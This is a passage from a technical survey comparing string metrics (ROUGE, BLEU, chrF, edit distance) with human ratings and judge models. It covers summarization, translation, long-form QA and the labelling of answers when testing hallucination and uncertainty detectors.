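On BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranks the three models in the reverse of the readers' order. The dataset's references help explain why. Its creators used the first sentence of each article as the reference and gave models the rest, so a model trained on it learns to guess facts that the remaining text may not contain. Readers who ranked BRIO worst often mentioned wrong or misleading information. ROUGE scores are higher for summaries that resemble the missing first sentence, and BRIO had learned to write such summaries.

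T0's scores fit the same explanation. It outscored GPT-3 on the three datasets it had trained on, but GPT-3 led by 22.2 to 21.4 on Newsroom, which T0 had not trained on.

The human ratings cover newer articles than the ROUGE scores do, because GPT-3 might have seen the older ones in training. That weakens the comparison slightly, but gaps of 7 and 20 points are too large to dismiss. Readers may also have liked GPT-3's CNN summaries because they were longer, at about 68 words against BRIO's 58. Readers' tastes also differed, and all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

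*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) rescored summaries from the same three models. ROUGE again rated GPT-3's summaries low, contrary to the readers' preferences, and so did BARTScore, which is based on the probability that a language model assigns to a text. A language model prompted to rate each aspect of quality agreed with the readers. The study reused the 2022 material, so it was not an independent replication. Results from newer models provide separate support, since ROUGE-L also failed to reflect large differences in judged quality on the novels in HELMET. Following instructions well does not require a model to imitate a dataset's references.

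### The time needed to correct a text

If a person will correct every output before anyone uses it, correction time is a more useful measure than general quality. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) measured correction time for doctors' notes on their patients.

Five practising doctors listened to 57 mock consultations. For each one, they corrected five notes, four written by language models and one by the doctor who had held the consultation, without knowing that one was human. They also listed every false statement and omission. The models' notes took 136 seconds to correct on average, and the human ones 97. The table gives Spearman correlations with correction time when the reference was the consulting doctor's note, with signs reversed where a high score means a good note:

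| Measure | Correlation with correction time |
|---|---|
| Edit distance in characters | 0.547 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 |
| METEOR | 0.415 |
| Length of the note, without any reference | 0.413 |
| Seven ROUGE variants | 0.334–0.409 |
| chrF | 0.341 |
| Word error rate | 0.239 |

The number of sentences in a note predicted correction time better than any ROUGE variant. Edit distance predicted it best, although it is the crudest of the metrics that compare a note with a reference.

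Moramarco and colleagues suggest that this is because edit distance, like correction time, measures an amount of work. A doctor has to type what is missing and delete what is wrong, and edit distance counts the characters involved. Typing probably takes most of the time, since correction time correlated more strongly with the number of omissions (0.781) than with the number of false statements (0.599). ROUGE measures a proportion. A note that leaves out half of a 20-word reference has the same ROUGE-1 recall as one that leaves out half of a 200-word reference, but the second needs ten times as much typing. Raw edit distance also tends to grow with the length of a note, and long notes take longer to read.

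Edit distance doesn't have this advantage for every purpose. When Moramarco and colleagues averaged each metric over three kinds of reference, ROUGE-4 correlated with the total number of errors at 0.745 and edit distance at 0.650. For programmers correcting code, whether the code passed its tests predicted their effort better than edit similarity did.

The choice of reference had a larger effect than the choice of metric. Edit distance reached 0.780 against the corrected version of the same note, but that is circular, since nobody has the corrected version until the work is done. It fell to 0.453 against the rough notes the doctors made while listening. Even the 0.547 with the consulting doctor's note as the reference may be a little high, because that note was among the five that the doctors corrected, and it matches itself perfectly.

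In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, Reiter argues that a useful metric should have a correlation of at least 0.7, and ideally 0.85, with high-quality human evaluation. Reiter, who took part in the study of doctors' notes, points out that edit distance also falls short of this standard. A developer could reasonably use edit distance to choose which versions of a system to test, then time real corrections before deciding between them.

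### Trivial baselines for long answers

Questions that need a paragraph-long answer give writers even more freedom than summaries do. ELI5 is a dataset of such questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with about 12 human answers per question. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard and examines how meaningful that lead was.

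They scored two methods that don't try to answer the question. One repeats the question five times, and the other returns the answer to a randomly chosen training question. RAG and BART + DPR, in the table below, are real systems that look up Wikipedia passages before writing an answer. The human answers to the test questions are hidden, so the last row has no test score.

| Method | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
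|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |

Two trivial methods, repeating the question and returning a random training answer, both score higher than RAG. Repeating the question also beats BART + DPR on the validation questions. Repetition scores well because the question names the topic and longer outputs score higher on this dataset. A random training answer has the wrong topic but the right style and length. A reader would quickly see that neither method answers the question.

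The human answers scored lower than those from Krishna and colleagues' system, yet people who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. The human answers may have scored low partly because Reddit users can read earlier replies and avoid repeating them, which lowers the overlap between one person's answer and the others.

Krishna and colleagues also replaced the system's retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, and ROUGE-L barely changed, falling from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges had no clear preference between the two sets of answers either, so the similar scores correctly indicated that they were equally good. But the system's high score was not evidence that retrieval helped. One reason retrieval made so little difference is that at least 81% of the validation questions had a close paraphrase in the training data.

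These baselines take minutes to run and are worth including whenever someone scores long answers by overlap. If a system scores only a point or two above the repeated question, its score is no evidence that it answers anything. Even a wide lead is weak evidence, because the human answers scored only 1.2 points above the repeated question.

### BLEU and chrF for translations

Overlap works best for translation, where the source text fixes the content. Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, checking the progress of translation systems during development, but not for grading individual texts, evaluating other kinds of generated text, or testing scientific hypotheses. Oliva and colleagues (2025) similarly found that how well metrics in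 general agree with people varies by task and dataset, as it does for judge models.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest for translation metrics. The 2025 contest covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each. In the official results, judge models were best at ranking whole systems (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). But on individual translations, chrF was in the top three groups, together with BERTScore and YiSi-1, which both use a language model's representations of words. All three outranked the judge models and metrics trained on human ratings.

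Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and don't claim to have explained it. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, which may have hurt metrics trained on older data. The choice of texts may also have helped chrF. To save effort, people rated only the half of the texts whose translations differed most between systems, and the organisers used chrF to measure those differences.

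In 2026 the best judge models led on both tasks. *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan team's report on its translation models, reproduces the results for eight translation directions. The score for individual translations measures how closely differences in the metric's scores follow differences in human ratings. The score for systems measures how often the metric ranks two systems in the same order as human raters do, allowing for how certain each comparison is.

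| Metric | Kind | Individual translations | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | judge model | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | judge model | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | string metric | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | string metric | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL | trained on human ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| GEMBA, using Llama 3.3 70B | judge model | 0.510 | 0.884 |
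| BERTScore | word representations | 0.496 | 0.858 |

The three judge models had the source text but no reference, so the top two beat chrF without the reference it uses. chrF and spBLEU, which is BLEU with a standard way of splitting text in any language into pieces, both ranked systems better than the two trained metrics in the table, which were designed to replace string metrics. The Hunyuan team writes that all the evaluators based on large language models clearly outperform conventional metrics, but in its own table the Llama judge is behind chrF on both measures.

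Metrics fall short on individual translations partly because human ratings are noisy. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. No metric can closely predict a single rating when ratings vary this much between annotators.

chrF is a better default string metric than spBLEU. Its advantage is tiny for ranking systems but clearer on individual translations, and it depends less than ordinary BLEU on how software splits text into words. A strong judge model is more accurate than either metric, particularly for choosing the better of two translations of the same sentence.

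## Turning similarity scores into right-or-wrong labels

Researchers also use string metrics to test methods that predict which of a model's answers are wrong. Some of these methods look for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Others estimate how uncertain the model is, on the assumption that a model is wrong more often when it is unsure. Both kinds of detector give each answer a number, and a higher number means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

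To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Human labels are expensive, so many papers compute each answer's similarity to the reference and apply a cut-off. For example, an answer counts as right if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.5 and as a hallucination otherwise. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 recent evaluations of uncertainty methods, nine of which took at least some of their labels from ROUGE, BLEU or token F1.

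There is no agreed cut-off score for counting an answer as right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) lists four earlier papers that used a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.5, one that used a token F1 of 0.3, and others that tried a range of values from 0.1 to 1.0. A lower cut-off lets wordier answers count as right. With a one-word reference, an answer that contains the reference can have up to three words at a cut-off of 0.5 and up to five at 0.3.

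*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors in both directions. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so this correct answer scores only 2/13, or 0.15, and fails at both cut-offs. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes". The reference is "24 episodes", so this wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes at both.

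### How AUROC measures a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher number than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Take six invented answers to questions whose references all have two words:

| Answer | Really right? | Words | Detector's number | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at a cut-off of 0.3 |
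|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | right |
| 2 | yes | 3 | 0.30 | 0.8 | right |
| 3 | yes | 14 | 0.20 | 0.25 | wrong |
| 4 | no | 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | right |
| 5 | no | 9 | 0.80 | 0 | wrong |
| 6 | no | 12 | 0.25 | 0 | wrong |

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine right-wrong pairs. The detector orders all of them correctly except the pair of answers 2 and 6, so its true AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Word count is a poor detector, ordering six of the nine pairs correctly for an AUROC of 0.67.

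The cut-off mislabels answers 3 and 4, because answer 3 is a full sentence and answer 4 is short and shares a word with its reference. With those labels, the detector's AUROC falls to 5/9, or 0.56, while word count's is 1.0. The two wrong labels out of six rank the worse detector first because both errors depend on length.

### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli and colleagues prove that the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are related to the detector's numbers. Let A be a detector's true AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are independent of the detector's numbers, Santilli and colleagues' result simplifies to:

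measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score 0.71, and one with 0.70 appears to score 0.64. Both move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher. The multiplier depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every detector, and the expected order is correct as long as a + b is greater than 1. The gap shrinks, here from 0.10 to 0.07, so researchers need more questions to be sure of it.

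Ielanskyi and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simpler formula. If each label has probability p of being flipped and the true AUROC is A, the measured AUROC is A × (1 − 2p) + p. Flipping one label in ten would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. The two formulas agree when right and wrong answers are equally common.

If the labeling errors are related to the detector's scores, the multiplier no longer applies. If the cut-off tends to reject right answers that the detector also scores as likely wrong, those mislabeled answers count in the detector's favor, and its measured AUROC is too high. If the cut-off tends to reject right answers that the detector scores as likely right, the measured AUROC is too low. The size and direction of this error differ between detectors, so their ranking can change, and a larger test set won't correct it.

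Answer length can produce this kind of error because it affects both the similarity score and the detector's output. ROUGE-L F1 falls as an answer gets longer. Many detectors are also more likely to flag long answers as wrong, some of them by construction. One common method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of error. The product shrinks with every added token, even if the model gives each one the same probability.

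There may be shared causes other than length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could make a model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. Such causes are harder to spot than length, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### What the cut-off does to the labels

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of labelling metric matters by running eight detectors on four models' answers to questions from four datasets, changing only the metric. They compared seven: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, token F1, two scores based on a language model's representations of the text, and two judge models. One judge was AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and the other was a large Qwen model that followed a prompt. The models answering the questions were asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so most right answers were longer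 than their references.

The detectors' ranking changed with the labelling method. The product of the token probabilities, perplexity (which averages over the tokens instead of multiplying) and detectors trained on labelled answers changed rank the most. Measuring an answer's length did about as well as the real detectors when the labels came from string overlap or text representations, but came last when the labels came from the judges.

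Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers, 150 from each of three datasets, to find out which labels to trust. The two judges agreed most with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1. All the answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The annotators judged only whether an answer meant the same as the reference and were told not to use their own knowledge, so any mistakes in the references remain in the human labels.

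How well ROUGE-L F1 agreed with the annotators depended heavily on the cut-off. The best cut-off varied between datasets and with how wordy the answers were, and a badly chosen one gave nearly every answer the same label. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) had already found that assessments of the same uncertainty measures were inconsistent across cut-offs, whether the score was ROUGE, METEOR or a similarity based on text representations.

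Tuning the cut-off on human labels doesn't always help. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for several metrics meant to measure hallucination in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. On two sets of dialogues, two of the tuned metrics marked every response as a hallucination. They still seemed to agree with more accurate metrics, because most of the responses were hallucinations. Anyone who uses a cut-off should therefore report what share of the answers it marks as right.

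ROUGE-L recall did better than ROUGE-L F1 because extra words in the output can't lower it. With a cut-off of 1, it is almost the same test as containment, except that other words may come between the reference words. The *Pride and Prejudice* sentence has a recall of 1 and passes, while "23 episodes" has a recall of 0.5 and fails.

Recall has the same weakness as containment, which Santilli and colleagues acknowledge. A model that lists several answers can be marked right if one of them happens to be correct. Recall also agreed with the annotators less well than the judges did. Some measures of a detector's performance use similarity scores directly and need no cut-off, but length would still affect them if it affects the similarity scores.

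### Two sets of labels, two rankings

Janiak and colleagues compared rankings under ROUGE labels with rankings under a judge's labels. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with instructions to be as brief as possible. Each answer got one label from ROUGE-L F1, with a cut-off of 0.3, and another from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the reference answer. Refusals counted as hallucinations in the judge's labels.

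Four of the detectors were:

- perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer, on average
- Semantic Entropy, which samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they are spread over the groups
- Eigenscore, which compares the model's internal representations of several sampled answers
- eRank, which estimates how many dimensions the internal representations of an answer take up

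These are Llama's results, averaged over the three datasets, with no examples in the prompt:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels (rank) | AUROC, judge labels (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 (1) | 0.638 (4) |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 (2) | 0.686 (3) |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.751 (3) | 0.760 (1) |
| Perplexity | 0.715 (4) | 0.725 (2) |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 |

The detector eRank came first under ROUGE labels but last under the judge's labels. Its lead under ROUGE was slim and uncertain, since the top three detectors were within 0.014 of one another and the figures come from a single run. Under the judge's labels, however, it trailed Semantic Entropy by 0.122, a large gap. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank as a new way to detect hallucinations, and they present its fall as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

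Length alone beat all four detectors under ROUGE labels. For Mistral, it scored 0.908 under ROUGE and 0.644 under the judge, while the best detector scored 0.817 under ROUGE. The detectors whose scores fell most on Llama's answers were also strongly correlated with length (0.76 for eRank and 0.83 for Eigenscore, compared with 0.44 for Semantic Entropy). Perplexity was an exception, as its AUROC hardly changed for Llama despite a correlation with length of 0.84.

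Some of the relation between length and error is real. Length still scored well above 0.5 under the judge's labels, and on Mistral's answers it beat perplexity. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last under judge labels, but the prompts may account for the difference. When Janiak and colleagues asked for brief answers, right answers averaged 29.5 in length and wrong ones 65.7. When they asked for detailed answers, the averages were 196.9 and 197.1. A model that rambles after being told to be brief is probably unsure, but length reveals little when the prompt dictates it. A detector may therefore legitimately use length, as long as the labels that test it don't depend on length.

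### Repeated sentences and examples in the prompt

Janiak and colleagues also tested what happens when an answer gets longer without saying anything new. They duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers and measured AUROC again:

| Dataset | No repeats | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

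The paper doesn't name the detector, although the starting scores on NQ-Open and TriviaQA are the same as perplexity's under ROUGE labels. It also doesn't explain why the scores rise, but the formula for ROUGE-L F1 suggests a reason. Repeating an answer adds words without adding matches. If an m-word answer contains the n-word reference, five copies of it score 2n/(5m + n), which reaches 0.3 only if m is at most about 1.13 × n. An answer identical to the reference still passes, but almost any extra word makes it fail. The labels then mostly separate bare answers from wordier ones, which is easy for a detector that responds to length.

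The opposite remedy is to make the answers shorter. Janiak and colleagues put five questions with brief answers in the prompt, and the ROUGE labels moved closer to the judge's. The last column of this table takes the six possible pairs of the four detectors and counts those that the two sets of labels put in opposite orders, using averages over the three datasets:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Right by ROUGE, NQ-Open | Right by judge, NQ-Open | Detector pairs in opposite orders |
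|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 24.2% | 43.2% | 5 of 6 |
| Llama | five | 28.1% | 29.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Mistral | none | 7.8% | 39.0% | 1 of 6 |
| Mistral | five | 20.9% | 35.8% | 4 of 6 |

For Llama, the examples nearly removed the problem. Perplexity came first and eRank last under both sets of labels, and only Semantic Entropy and Eigenscore changed places. (Llama's accuracy under the judge fell partly because it refused 692 questions instead of 139.)

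For Mistral, the examples narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels but made the ranking of detectors under ROUGE labels worse. With the examples, Semantic Entropy came last of the four detectors under ROUGE labels but first under the judge's. Without them, ROUGE labeled most of Mistral's right answers wrong, yet happened to put all but one pair of detectors in the right order. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking holds, because the ranking depends on which answers are mislabeled.

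The cut-off causes much of the trouble. Janiak and colleagues tested how well ROUGE's raw scores separated answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. With no examples in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, better than BLEU, BERTScore or either of two trained metrics. ROUGE's raw scores carry some information about correctness, but a fixed cut-off of 0.3 loses much of it by failing nearly every answer written as a full sentence.

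### Reading the reported figures

The best-known number from this study is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE labels to 0.584 under the judge's labels, a difference of 0.268, which is 45.9% of the lower figure but 31% of the higher one. Another table in the paper gives drops as a percentage of the higher figure, so eRank's average drop on Llama's answers appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Since guessing scores 0.5, perplexity's lead over guessing is a more informative measure. It fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

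Mistral's perplexity was lower for longer answers (correlation −0.42), so labels that penalise long answers should have made perplexity look worse as a detector. Its AUROC of 0.852 is hard to explain unless low perplexity counted as the sign of a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues may have scored each detector in whichever direction worked better, since no AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5, even for detectors that barely beat guessing. Someone using a detector in practice would have to know the direction in advance.

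The human check of the labels covered 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, each judged by three people. Precision here is the share of answers marked as hallucinations that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that were marked:

| Labels | Precision | Recall | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

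All these figures fit one set of counts, if agreement means Cohen's kappa. The annotators would have marked 70 of the 200 answers as wrong, and each method would have rejected 67 of those. The judge would also have rejected 24 of the 130 right answers, and ROUGE would have rejected 100.

Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study ROUGE's failures. The counts imply that the sample also included many agreements, but it was not a random sample of Mistral's answers. The table is good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two disagree, but it doesn't show how often ROUGE mislabels an ordinary answer.

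The paper's text also contradicts this table. An earlier version of *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations, the reverse of what the table shows. The version published in November 2025 corrects one passage, but another still mentions ROUGE's "high precision". The table is more credible than the text because its figures are consistent with one another. A later version may have settled the matter, so it is worth checking for one before quoting the result.

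### Choosing labels for a comparison

With so many possible metrics and cut-offs, a researcher can also pick whichever makes a favoured method look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help by counting how often each of 14 methods reached the top three, first with labels from several judges and then with whichever labels suited the method best. A method that uses only the least probable token rose from 12.5% of the comparisons to 50%, and one that uses only the answer's length rose from 31% to 56%. If a paper reports a single cut-off without giving a reason, readers can't rule out this kind of selection, so results at several cut-offs are more convincing.

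The safest course is to use questions whose answers a program can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues use programming problems with tests, and *MCQA-Eval* (2025) proposes multiple-choice questions. A detector that does well on these may not do as well on free-form answers, so free-form answers still need labels.

When a task requires free-form answers, Santilli and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues both recommend a judge model, provided someone has checked it against human labels. A judge's errors could also be related to a detector's scores, especially if the same model is used for both. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest computing AUROC separately with labels from several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate was as high as 0.04, which is as large as many differences between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved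 it, and using more than ten reduced it little further. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark with three sets of deliberately faulty labels, whose errors depend on the answer, and finds that such errors hinder detection.

If labels must come from string similarity, a ROUGE-L recall of 1 is a better test than an F1 cut-off for questions with one short answer. The results should also include answer length as a baseline detector. Length is easy to compute, and a method that can't beat it may only be detecting long answers.

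## Deciding between a string metric and a judge model

If the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model answers "the FBI", exact match, containment and token F1 all give 0. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses this example to explain why it grades answers with a judge model instead. The judge is a language model that is given the question, the reference and the output, and asked to decide whether the output agrees with the reference. It can recognise an abbreviation that nobody listed in advance, but it makes mistakes that string metrics don't.

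### What the reference adds

A judge without a reference has to know the answer itself. With one, it only has to compare two texts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured the difference on competition mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers reliably. They graded one model's answers in several ways and compared the verdicts with the program's. The measure is Scott's pi, which is like Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from both graders' labels pooled together:

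| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

DeepSeek-V3 has almost 400 times as many parameters as the small Qwen model, but the reference mattered far more than the size.

Chandak and colleagues then compared judge models with human graders on answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of hard exam questions. Recent judges that were given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. When strong judges had no reference answer, over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

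These results apply to questions with a single right answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to answer without the options, which removed more than half. They also didn't test outputs designed to fool the judge, such as vague answers or several answers at once.

### Agreement with humans

Three studies compared judge models with string metrics, each on its own set of human-labelled answers. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts, such as the songs nominated for an award, and had people mark 3,313 list items as right or wrong. In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) had five native Telugu speakers rate 400 answers to quiz questions on a scale of 1 to 5. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) compared five judges with containment on four models' answers to English factual questions.

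| Study | Measure | Judge | String metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListQA | kappa | 0.793 | 0.735 (ROUGE-1 of at least 0.5) |
| VākQA | Spearman | 0.86 | 0.49 (token F1), 0.37 (exact match) |
| DAFE, three datasets | kappa | 0.73–0.97 | 0.37–0.61 (containment) |

The DAFE row leaves out TriviaQA, where so many answers were right that kappa was low for every method.

The judge's lead is smallest on ListQA. It agreed with the human label on 92.8% of items, and the ROUGE cut-off agreed on 89.3%, so the judge made about a third fewer errors. Most items are short names, dates or titles, which leave little room for paraphrase. The program also separated the items and paired each with its closest reference before scoring, so ROUGE never scored a whole reply.

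Correct Telugu answers could differ more from the reference. One question was which regions of India often suffer cyclones, and the reference answer was "The East coastal regions". A model correctly named four states on that coast and got an F1 of 0.

The 0.86 for the Telugu judge, Gemini, may be a little high. Akkiraju and colleagues revised the judge's prompt to raise its correlation with the human ratings, and they don't report testing the final prompt on a separate set of answers. Gemini had also written a quarter of the answers. Smaller judges did worse, and Gemma-3-4B reached only 0.57, not far above token F1.

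Other studies show how much a judge's accuracy depends on the task:

- In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge's kappa with two human graders was 0.69 and 0.64, while the graders' kappa with each other was 0.82. Most of the judge's errors were too lenient.
- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on legal questions, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It was too strict, wrongly rejecting 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepting 0.9%.
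- In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), on a university policy assistant, GPT-5.4 graded correctness from 0 to 2 and had a kappa of only 0.144 with the human raters. It averaged 1.44 and they averaged 1.24. The judge worked from the passages that the assistant had retrieved, which may not have contained the right answer.

Since judges can be too strict or too lenient, there is no standard correction to apply to their scores.

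### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge model can grade an answer by its own knowledge instead of the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing references with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced "Gianluigi Buffon" with "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. They wrote a one-sentence answer to match each name and told the judge to grade both against the reference it was given. With the wrong reference, a judge that follows the instruction accepts the Joyce John II answer and rejects the Buffon one.

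Here are some results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with references replaced at random by others of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

Half the answers match the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama scored less than that, which means it also accepted many answers that contradicted the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model.

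Better prompts helped only partly. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The loss almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that matched the answer the judge would have given. So the judges could follow the procedure, but often didn't when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

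In an ordinary benchmark most references are right, and when one is wrong, a judge that ignores it may reach the better verdict. Ignoring the reference matters when references are meant to differ from common knowledge, as in questions about a fictional world or about facts that have changed since the judge was trained. Containment avoids this failure completely because it only checks whether the reference appears in the answer, so it would accept any sentence with "Joyce John II" in it. For the same reason, it can't detect a wrong reference.

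Neither string metrics nor judge models solve the problem of incomplete references. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges that rely only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't help if they all share the error.

### Length, style and new versions

Judges can also respond to how an answer is written. *Judging the Judges* (2026) asked judges to choose between an answer and a padded version of it. Three judges preferred the padded version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the original (−0.12). Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured neat formatting, confident wording, and answers from their own model family.

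These biases do not always change a ranking. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every judge preferred longer spoken replies when people rated two replies equally, but the order of the systems barely changed because no system benefited much more than the others. The evidence for these biases also comes largely from tests in which the judge chooses the better of two answers. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family when they only had to match an answer to a reference.

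A string metric can't identify a model family or be influenced by a confident tone, but answer length still affects both token F1 and containment.

Changing the judge model can change the scores of the same answers. When Akkiraju and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-12B as the judge of 2,001 Telugu answers, 46% of the scores fell, 21% rose and 33% stayed the same. Gemma gave "March 23" the lowest mark because the number was in words in the reference. Yet Gemma had given higher scores than Gemini on average on the 400 answers that people had rated, so a judge's leniency on one set of answers doesn't reliably predict its leniency on another.

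The choice of judge hardly mattered on ListQA. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored one model's 9,045 answers with three smaller judges, and even the scores from the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original judge's scores. Running the same judge five times changed a model's average score by less than 0.002. Deciding whether two short names refer to the same thing is easier than rating a Telugu answer from 1 to 5, which probably explains the difference.

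A newer judge model isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's models, and found a robust improvement only when Qwen3 went from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of answers from the same field before using it. If all the scores have shifted by the same amount, subtracting that amount is enough. If the ranking of the answers has changed, subtraction can't restore it, and the new judge has to rescore everything. If the new judge's scores no longer separate good answers from bad, it should not be used. A string metric doesn't need these checks or corrections as long as the software and settings stay the same.

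### Tasks where the wording is the target

In some tasks, an output with the right meaning but the wrong words is a failure. A string metric suits these tasks better than a judge model, because the judge tolerates paraphrase.

Transcription is usually scored by word error rate, or by the same calculation on characters for languages without spaces between words. Counting the changes needed to correct a transcript makes sense because it is supposed to be a copy of what someone said. However, the count ignores how much each error matters. In one of Akkiraju and colleagues' examples, a speech recogniser misheard two of the four words in a Telugu question about the cause of ringworm. The transcript became a question about whether "Samar" was caused by hunting, and the model that received it answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Two errors in less important words would have given the same error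 rate. Harmless differences, such as "twenty-three" for "23" or "going to" for "gonna", also count as errors unless the clean-up removes them.

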